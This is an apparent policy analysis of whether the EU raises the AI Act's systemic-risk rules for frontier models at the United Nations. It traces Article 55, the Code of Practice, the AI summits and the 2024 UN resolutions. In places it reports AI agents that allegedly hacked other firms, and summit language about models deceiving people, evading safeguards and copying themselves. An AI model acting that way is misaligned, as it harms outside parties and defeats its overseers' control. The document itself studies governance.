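# Whether EU diplomacy at the United Nations carries systemic-risk concerns about general-purpose AI

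## What the EU's systemic-risk rules say, and how to tell whether they reach the UN

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles regulate particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A short chapter regulates the large models on which such software often runs. Part of that chapter puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control.

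Governments also discuss AI at the United Nations (UN), where the EU speaks for itself alongside its 27 member states. Much of that discussion concerns human rights, access to technology and development. The EU could raise its concern about the most powerful models there, or only in Brussels and in smaller groups of like-minded states. Finding out which it has done requires knowing what the EU's own rules say and being able to recognise the same concern when a diplomat words it differently.

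### The rules for models with systemic risk

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Point 65 sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It has to affect the EU market significantly, either because the models reach so many users or because they cause, or could foreseeably cause, harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It also has to be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it.

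The definition therefore includes fundamental rights, so a European diplomat who talks about rights may still be talking about systemic risk. But the harm must come from advanced capabilities. A crude scoring program that wrongly cuts off thousands of families' benefits violates rights on a national scale, yet it poses no systemic risk in the Act's sense because the harm doesn't depend on such capabilities. The phrase "systemic risk" is also older than the Act. In finance it means the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, so a speaker who uses the phrase at the UN may not mean it in the Act's sense.

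"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard moves whenever the leading companies release something better, and it is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out the Act's shortcut: the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform. A supercomputer doing a billion billion of them every second would need about 116 days to get there. The Commission can also place a model in the tier by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. (That panel is an EU body and has nothing to do with the UN's Scientific Panel.)

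The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes the threshold as an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. It was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Because the threshold has stayed fixed while the definition moves with the leading models, more models cross it as developers use more compute for training, including some well behind the leaders. "Models with systemic risk" therefore only partly overlap with "frontier AI", the usual diplomatic phrase for the most capable models at a given time.

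*Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, gives the companies in this tier four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether these come from the model's development, release or use. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. And they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

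Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These rules apply to models on the European market. Article 55 does not commit the EU to seek the same duties for anyone else, so it would be a political choice for European diplomats to do so at the UN.

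Article 55 leaves open which risks a company has to look for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of that gap. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) concerns only the providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that those providers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as when a model helps someone make or use such a weapon;
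- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system;
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems, or attacks by the model itself;
- harmful manipulation of what people believe or do.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, they estimate its likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, add safeguards if it is not, and repeat these steps until every risk is acceptable.

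The Code is voluntary, as the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter stressed in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that doesn't sign it must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Signatories also meet with the Commission in a taskforce. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, they used the third meeting to discuss a proposal that providers estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier reached by any of their existing models. European officials therefore have a detailed working vocabulary for this subject, so a lack of terminology would not explain its absence from a UN text.

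### What applies in late 2026

The duties in Article 55 have bound companies since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. A procedural regulation of 20 July 2026, which the law firm Sorainen (2026) summarised, governs how officials evaluate models, including how they get access to them. The new enforcement team is small for the job, with 38 people according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

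The AI Office used the powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about uncontrolled attacks by their AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A week later, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies because their agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked other firms.

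Constantin added that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those cases. The text offers support for both views. Article 3 excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, while Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. It is also unclear how far the AI Office will go in enforcing the Act. An open letter publicised by the University of Pavia's CERNAI urges the Commission to use its powers over these models in full. Its signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

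The EU amended the Act in 2026 as part of a wider easing of its digital rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It left the definition of systemic risk and Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, but it changed the article on codes of practice. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and can no longer give a code general validity through a formal legal act. The large postponements apply to a different, better-known part of the Act.

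### The "high-risk" tier

That better-known part concerns "high-risk" AI systems. These rules cover something different from "systemic risk", though the two terms are easily confused in a speech. A system is high-risk because of what it is used for. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* divides the category into two groups, safety components and products that EU product law already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive areas like education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as one example.

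| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | What the model can do | What the system is for |
| Typical case | A leading company's newest large model | CV-sorting, exam-scoring or credit-scoring software |
| Main duties | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy |
| Main enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
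| State in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The same technology can fall under both sets of duties. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on a leading company's model, the leading company has the duties in Article 55, and the start-up will have the duties for high-risk systems.

"Human oversight" is the phrase most likely to mislead. In the high-risk rules it means that a person supervises a given system and can overrule it, as when a recruiter rejects the software's ranking. Loss of control is a much larger worry, about systems that nobody can stop. A UN statement in favour of human oversight may refer to either, and without further detail it is safer to assume the narrower meaning. Summaries of the systemic-risk rules also differ in which risks they list. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement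 of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report on the Commission's own announcement, says the most advanced providers must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. It omits weapons, which come first in CSET's list.

As the dates in the table show, when EU representatives spoke at the UN in the second half of 2026, Brussels was enforcing the systemic-risk rules, while the main high-risk duties were still a year or more away. The representatives could therefore have cited the systemic-risk rules as law already in effect.

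### Who speaks for Europe, and to whom

The EU is not a member of the UN, but since 2011 it has had enhanced observer status in the General Assembly. Its representatives can speak early in debates, present proposals that EU member states have agreed, and reply to other speakers. They cannot vote or sponsor resolutions, though the 27 member governments can, each in its own name.

Several people and institutions can therefore claim to speak for Europe, but their statements are not equally good evidence of a common position. The EU Delegation, the Union's diplomatic mission to the UN, delivers statements "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States". These are the best evidence because all 27 governments have to accept the text, though one reluctant government can get a sentence removed. The President of the European Council, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, usually gives the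 Union's address when heads of state and government gather in New York each September. The President of the European Commission and the commissioners speak with authority on laws that the Commission enforces, including the AI Act, but their speeches and signatures do not show that all 27 governments agreed. Member states also speak for themselves, often more freely.

The EU handles the same subject differently at home, where the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as Recital 31 of the Omnibus restates. The Commission can question OpenAI about loss-of-control risks on its own authority, but a joint EU statement on the same topic at the UN needs the agreement of 27 foreign ministries. Some of them may have no particular view on frontier AI and no wish to spend speaking time on it.

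The UN bodies also differ in membership and powers. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations, and when negotiators want one to pass without a vote, any determined group of states can hold out against a phrase. The Security Council has 15 members and deals with threats to international peace. It can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. France is a permanent member, and Denmark, Greece and Latvia held elected seats in 2026. The EU itself speaks there only by invitation.

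Two newer UN bodies deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, so a European member does not represent the EU. The panel reports each year on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society exchange views; it first met in Geneva in July 2026. Unlike the AI Office, neither body can demand documents from a company. An EU diplomat who wanted to bring the substance of Article 55 to the UN could seek only wording in a resolution, a topic on the Dialogue's agenda or a question for the panel to study.

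### A three-question test

Diplomatic texts rarely copy the AI Act's terms, so a search for "systemic risk" would both miss relevant passages and catch irrelevant ones. Three questions do better, for a speech as much as for a resolution:

- Model: does it name general-purpose or frontier models, as opposed to AI at large?
- Hazard: does it name a severe hazard, such as loss of control or weapons misuse?
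- Duty: does it name a duty, such as testing, incident reporting or a capability threshold?

Article 55 meets all three, though it relies on other texts for one of them. It names general-purpose models with systemic risk and plainly states the duties of adversarial testing, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It describes the hazard only as "systemic risks", but this passes because Article 3 gives the term a legal definition and the Code of Practice links it to weapons and loss of control. A UN text has no such supporting definitions, so "systemic risks" without further explanation should not count as naming a hazard.

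Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* quotes a principle of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The principle is sensible, but it meets none of the test's three criteria because it covers all AI systems, specifies no danger, and leaves open what anyone must do. Digital Watch contrasts the AI Act with OECD and UN texts because only the Act is binding. Legal force does not determine whether a text meets the criteria, since the Code of Practice meets all three despite being voluntary, and a binding text can meet none.

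Some borderline cases need a rule in advance. Disinformation is a common theme in UN speeches and resembles the Code's "harmful manipulation", but it counts as a hazard here only if the speaker connects it to the capabilities of advanced models. Calls to limit autonomous weapons do not count, because they concern military uses of AI, which the AI Act excludes entirely. Reasonable people could draw these lines slightly differently, but doing so would change the result for single sentences more than for the record as a whole.

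The test measures wording, which is an imperfect sign of effort, so what a text creates also matters. A leader can meet all three criteria in one paragraph and never raise the subject again. A resolution that meets none of them can set up a body that later examines frontier risk closely, and a government that cared about the risk might sensibly prefer that body to a paragraph about it.

The bigger difficulty is access, because states negotiate UN resolutions mostly in closed informal meetings that leave no public transcript. The public sees only the final text, the list of sponsors, the speeches at adoption and occasionally a leaked draft. If a joint EU statement doesn't mention loss of control, the EU may not have cared about it, but it is also possible that one member state objected, the drafters ran out of speaking time, or the diplomats pressed the point privately and lost. The public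 record can show what the EU said publicly and what it obtained, but an issue's absence from that record doesn't prove that the EU never raised it.

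## November 2023 to February 2026: what Europeans said and signed at the AI summits

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, almost a year before the AI Act entered into force, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned the European Parliament about advanced AI in starker terms than the Act uses. She quoted a statement by hundreds of developers and academics that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She then proposed an international body for AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would study AI's risks and benefits together, so that governments could respond quickly and jointly.

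The IPCC is a UN body. Von der Leyen left open whether its AI counterpart should be one too. The only existing effort she named as a foundation was the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 group of rich democracies was writing principles for advanced AI. (The UN created a Scientific Panel of its own two years later.)

### Von der Leyen's four pillars

Von der Leyen added detail to the plan seven weeks later at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The French president and the German chancellor did not attend, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted, so von der Leyen was the most senior person speaking for Europe as a whole.

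Her speech, published as *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), treated the IPCC idea as a first thought that months of debate had since sharpened. She now wanted a system of oversight with four pillars:

- independent scientists, with public money and access to supercomputers, who can evaluate AI systems;
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety;
- reporting and follow-up of every significant incident caused by errors or misuse;
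- an international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers".

She took the third pillar from aviation, where investigators publish their findings on errors and airlines act on them, and the fourth from cybersecurity, where organisations warn one another of attacks. She reasoned that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so developers have to act fast when problems appear, before and after release. She also said that a developer's responsibility should grow with its model's capability and risks, and that public authorities should have binding rules and powers to intervene in case companies' self-regulation falls short.

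The European AI Office, which legislators were still discussing, would do much of this work. Von der Leyen wanted it to oversee the most advanced models, help develop tests for frontier systems, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. She also wanted it to have a "global vocation", meaning cooperation with similar bodies abroad, starting with the new British and American AI safety institutes.

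Much of the domestic part of this plan became law. Article 55 requires evaluation and incident reporting, and the EU's expert panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The international part, which included shared testing standards and cross-border alerts, needed a forum, but von der Leyen didn't propose one. She didn't mention the UN or developing countries.

Neither speech passes the three-question test on its own. In September she named an extreme hazard but spoke of AI in general. At Bletchley she named frontier models and several duties, but the only catastrophe she described was the atomic bomb, as a lesson from history. Together, the speeches still leave little doubt about her concern.

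### The severe risks in writing: Bletchley and Seoul

The EU signed every main summit text in its own name. Over time, more member states signed alongside it, and the wording on frontier risk disappeared from the texts.

| Text | Member states signing beside the EU | Model | Hazard | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
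| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | France, Germany, Italy | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | All 27 | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | All 27 | No | No | No |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the time. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same way. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that Recital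 110 of the AI Act repeats.

The duty on developers is weaker. The governments said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing and evaluations, but they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans. The governments set no threshold and did not require incident reporting.

Much of the declaration concerns other matters, including human rights, bias, privacy, the Sustainable Development Goals and help for developing countries. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda accepted the whole text, as did China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Southern governments were therefore willing to endorse frontier-risk language when the text also addressed development, at least in a non-binding document among invited states.

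Most Southern governments did not attend the more practical session on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU, France, Germany and Italy among the participants in a leaders' meeting with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI. Of the Southern and Asian states outside the rich-country groups, only Singapore took part. Southern governments later criticised the summits as exclusive.

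The EU's signature represented all 27 member states, including the six that also signed individually. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that every member state's delegation approved the text, which was about catastrophic harm from frontier models, in a vote that lasted only from Friday 27 October to the following Monday.

That weakens one possible explanation for European reticence at the UN, that the 27 member states cannot agree on the subject. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because joining a host's text takes less conviction than writing one's own. The drafts for the next two summits also went to a Council working party on telecommunications, whose members may know far more about frontier AI than the foreign ministries that agree joint EU statements.

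The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, reproduced in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the most detailed text, which described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

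The ministers also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Proposals were to be ready for consideration before the next summit, in France. This is the summit text closest to Article 55 and the Code of Practice.

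Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a much shorter declaration. It recognises that frontier developers have a "particular responsibility" and notes companies' voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments without repeating their contents. It names no severe hazard. The strongest wording in Seoul therefore came from the larger group, which included Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. China and Brazil, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are not on the ministers' list.

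According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission showed European governments drafts of these texts on 8 May and on 13 May submitted versions revised after their comments. The note doesn't record which government asked for which changes, so it cannot show whether any of them tried to strengthen or weaken the passages on severe risk.

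### The network of institutes and the safety report

These first summits produced two lasting pieces of work, and the EU has a part in both. The first is a network of public bodies that test advanced AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the leaders had agreed to launch it, but the text they signed is more cautious, with a "shared ambition to develop" a network. Its members might exchange information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and build evaluations and data sets together. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* lists the EU, France, Germany and Italy among the founders.

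The EU was an unusual partner because it had a regulator, the AI Office, instead of a safety institute. The British and American institutes had no legal power over companies. The Seoul declaration allowed for this difference by including "supervisory bodies" among the institutions to be linked. The AI Office represented the EU when the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

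Much of von der Leyen's second pillar ended up in a small technical network outside the UN. Its ten or so member bodies have testing staff and can compare methods on a real model, which 193 diplomatic delegations could not do. But a country outside the network has no say in which risks the members test for.

The International AI Safety Report is a review of research on advanced AI that governments requested at Bletchley and that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The ministers in Seoul welcomed the work on it and looked forward to the full version before the French summit. The EU is one of many backers. It nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel, as did about 30 countries, the UN and the OECD. The British government provides the secretariat.

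The report resembles the IPCC-style body that von der Leyen had proposed more closely than anything else the summits produced, but with two large differences. It concentrates on risks, whereas she also wanted benefits studied, and governments do not negotiate its conclusions, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The UN has a slight link to the report through a nominee on its advisory panel, but the report is not a UN document.

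### Paris: a European host changes the subject

The full report appeared in January 2025, days before the Paris summit. The statement that governments signed there doesn't mention the report or include the thresholds promised in Seoul.

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes its scope as "broader" than that of the first two summits, with five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". That phrase comes from a passage about access and inclusion, so it may not have been aimed at people who worry about loss of control, but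 the programme gave their concerns little space. *AI Action Summit* (2025), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, found that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

The text fails all three parts of the test. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep working on only one risk, the risk to "information integrity", and they don't connect it to advanced models. Safety appears in a list of subjects for "global reflection", alongside sustainable development, gender equality, consumer protection and several others.

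France focused instead on promoting a platform for public-interest AI, meaning shared data, tools, computing power and training that serve the public. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the platform's founding members as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. France and India also led a working group on AI governance, made up of 29 states, several international organisations, companies and civil-society groups. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group spent seven months seeking consensus and mapping the fields that AI governance covers.

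The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in a version dated four days before the summit closed, still included a sentence about progress towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published text, the signatories only take note of discussions in other forums.

All 27 member states signed, along with the EU and 31 other countries. Signatories from the Global South included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and the African Union Commission also signed. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text offered too little of practical use on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

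No EU government complained on the record about the missing risks. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows a unanimous vote and one reservation, from Italy, which wanted more details before deciding whether to join the public-interest platform. Delegations had discussed drafts three times in January. Some may have asked for more on safety in comments that the Council did not publish, but they didn't insist, and they were dealing with a fellow member state.

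Paris is therefore the most telling of the four summits. It was the only one hosted by an EU government, so Europeans had more influence over its agenda and draft than at the others, yet its text was the first to omit frontier risk altogether. France could not dictate the text, since it had to satisfy a co-chair and collect dozens of signatures. But Britain faced similar constraints at Bletchley, where China and India took part, and still got the word "catastrophic" into the declaration.

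Von der Leyen also changed her emphasis. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was "focused on action", by which she meant investment and adoption. She announced that Europe aimed to raise €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion pledged by investors and industry and a €50 billion top-up. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) adds that €20 billion would go to "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models.

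At Bletchley she had mentioned predictions of machines that can reason within five years, and in Paris she mentioned predictions of models approaching human reasoning within one. Yet her Paris speech did not warn of extinction or mention incident reporting or alerts. She presented the AI Act as a single set of safety rules that spares companies 27 national ones, then promised to cut red tape.

European leaders were now choosing to raise a different subject in front of other governments, but the law had not changed. The Commission's experts were drafting the Code of Practice at the time, and the duties for models with systemic risk took effect on schedule six months later.

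### New Delhi: access, skills and voluntary measures

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 went further in the same direction. Its declaration, reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, including skills, affordable access to AI, energy efficiency and science. The signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They name no frontier model, severe hazard or duty. AFP's report in Daily Sabah (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

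The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later total of 91. The endorsers include all 27 member states, about forty countries of the global South, such as Bangladesh and Tanzania, as well as China, Russia, Iran and, this time, the United States and Britain. Few texts on the risks of frontier models would have attracted such a wide range of endorsers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the week brought substantial investment but few binding commitments, which disappointed people who had hoped for a real shift in global governance.

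This was an odd text for the EU to sign, because it mentions voluntary measures and no legal duties for developers, while the EU's own binding rules had already applied to the most advanced models for half a year. Member states saw the wording in advance. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which delegations received on 10 February, is practically identical to the final version. The draft is marked "revised" on its cover page, so negotiations had already taken place, and Europeans had either asked for safety language earlier and failed to get it or never asked.

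The European Commission's press release, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), suggests that safety was not a priority. In it, Henna Virkkunen, who endorsed the declaration for the EU, spoke of attracting talent and strengthening Europe's AI capabilities. During the trip she launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build large European models. The press release uses "frontier" for models that Europe wants to own, while the Bletchley declaration had used it for models that might do catastrophic harm.

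Companies used the word in a similar way. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), they made voluntary "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" in New Delhi, one of which concerns evidence about jobs and how people use AI.

The hosts' choice of subject seems to have weakened the wording at least as much as Southern resistance did. The list of signatories grew from 29 to about 90 over the period, and larger groups do tend to settle for weaker text. But the first big weakening came in Paris, and many of the Southern governments that signed there had accepted much stronger language before. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Seoul passages on biological weapons and models that evade oversight. European leaders returned to frontier risk only later in 2026, including in the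 Paris Call of that November.

### What the summits passed on to the UN

The Bletchley signatories resolved to work through "existing international fora" and future summits. They explicitly mentioned the UN only when referring to its development goals. The leaders in Seoul named the UN first in a list of organisations they wanted to work with, welcomed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and looked forward to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that states were then negotiating. The ministers cited Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, and stressed "multilateral discussion to promote AI safety and security".

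The two tracks came no closer than that. Nobody in Seoul asked a UN body to take up thresholds or evaluations, and the ministers kept that work for the next summit. An innocent reason is that in May 2024 the UN had no AI body that could have taken it on.

By February 2025 that excuse was weaker, because the finished Compact had promised a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start both, and the Élysée lists the UN itself as a signatory. This was the clearest support for the UN in any of the summit texts, and all 27 EU governments gave it. But the statement did not mention severe risks, so it gave the new bodies no mandate to examine them. The signatories also asked governments to ensure "complementarity" and avoid "duplication", which a diplomat could use to argue that frontier testing should stay with the network of institutes.

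The New Delhi declaration, five months before the first Global Dialogue, doesn't name the UN, although one of its endorsers, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, is a UN agency.

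## 2024: the first UN texts on AI and the EU's part in them

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It adopted a second in July and the Global Digital Compact, which has a chapter on AI, in September. The EU was finishing the AI Act during the same period. Its negotiators had agreed on the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and member governments gave final approval on 21 May. European diplomats in New York could therefore have drawn on the Act's systemic-risk rules during most of the negotiations on these texts.

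The three-question test gives a poor result for all of them, though the first comes closer than its title suggests.

| Text | Led by | Model | Hazard | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution 78/265, March | United States | In passing | No | Weakly |
| Resolution 78/311, July | China | No | No | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | No | No | No |

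### The American resolution

The United States drafted UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Nineteen EU member states were among the sponsors when the draft appeared on 11 March. The other eight had joined by the day of adoption, according to the General Assembly's list, as had China, India, Nigeria and many other Southern states. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports more than 120 backers besides the United States. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, according to its record.

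The EU, all 27 member states and the other early supporters publicly appealed for the resolution in the European Union's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The American delegation delivered it on 14 March, the day after the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act. The signatories described what AI could do about poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education, but mentioned no danger from AI.

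The resolution applies only to AI in "the non-military domain", and most of its eight pages concern development, access and rights. In the one paragraph on risks, the governments warned that AI designed or used improperly or maliciously could slow development, widen digital divides, entrench bias, weaken privacy and damage the integrity of information. They added that it could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", which is the closest they came to describing a severe hazard. That phrase could cover terrorism with biological weapons as well as fraud with a chatbot, but nothing else in the text suggests the former, and the resolution does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

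The resolution's passages on what to do about risk come closer to the AI Act, and all four duties in Article 55 have a rough counterpart in them. The Assembly encourages governments to promote testing AI systems and mitigating their risks "prior to the deployment and use" of those systems. It also encourages channels for users and third parties to report misuse and incidents, and more investment in physical security and the security of AI systems. But the Assembly was addressing governments, qualified its request with "where appropriate", and had every kind of AI in mind. Article 55 requires a developer to report serious incidents to a regulator, whereas the resolution only encourages ways for people outside the company to report them and doesn't specify who must receive the reports. These differences are why the table uses the word "weakly".

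The governments came close to naming frontier models once, in a clause about sharing information on the benefits and risks of AI, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". They mentioned large language models only to ask for training data in more languages. They referred to human oversight in the narrower sense of people reviewing automated decisions or offering a human alternative to them.

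### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

Someone who knew the resolution's central phrase from its use by the US government might still have read frontier risk into it. The White House had used the phrase in July 2023 for voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, which covered models more powerful than any then on the market. President Biden used it again in the title of his executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The order described the models of concern as ones that might help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that might themselves evade human control.

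On the same day, the G7 published the principles and code of conduct of its Hiroshima Process. They use the phrase for a similar purpose and apply to organisations developing "advanced AI systems". The EU takes part in the G7, so by early 2024 policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had used the phrase in connection with concerns that included weapons and loss of control.

At the UN, the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" took on another meaning. The resolution defines such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and privacy, responsible, and oriented towards sustainable development. These qualities are a poor measure of danger, since a very dangerous model could have most of them and a weak model none. The governments added that the standard should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and fair access to its benefits.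 This was a sensible precaution for Southern states, since rich countries could use a safety standard to keep technology from them, but it made the phrase as much about access as about safety.

The claim that this phrase brought frontier risk into UN language is therefore about half right. Testing before release, incident reporting and the expression "advanced artificial intelligence systems" resemble the Hiroshima texts and probably came from them. But the resolution leaves out the dangers that had prompted those measures. A diplomat could cite it in support of testing, but it gives no reason to test the most capable models more rigorously than others.

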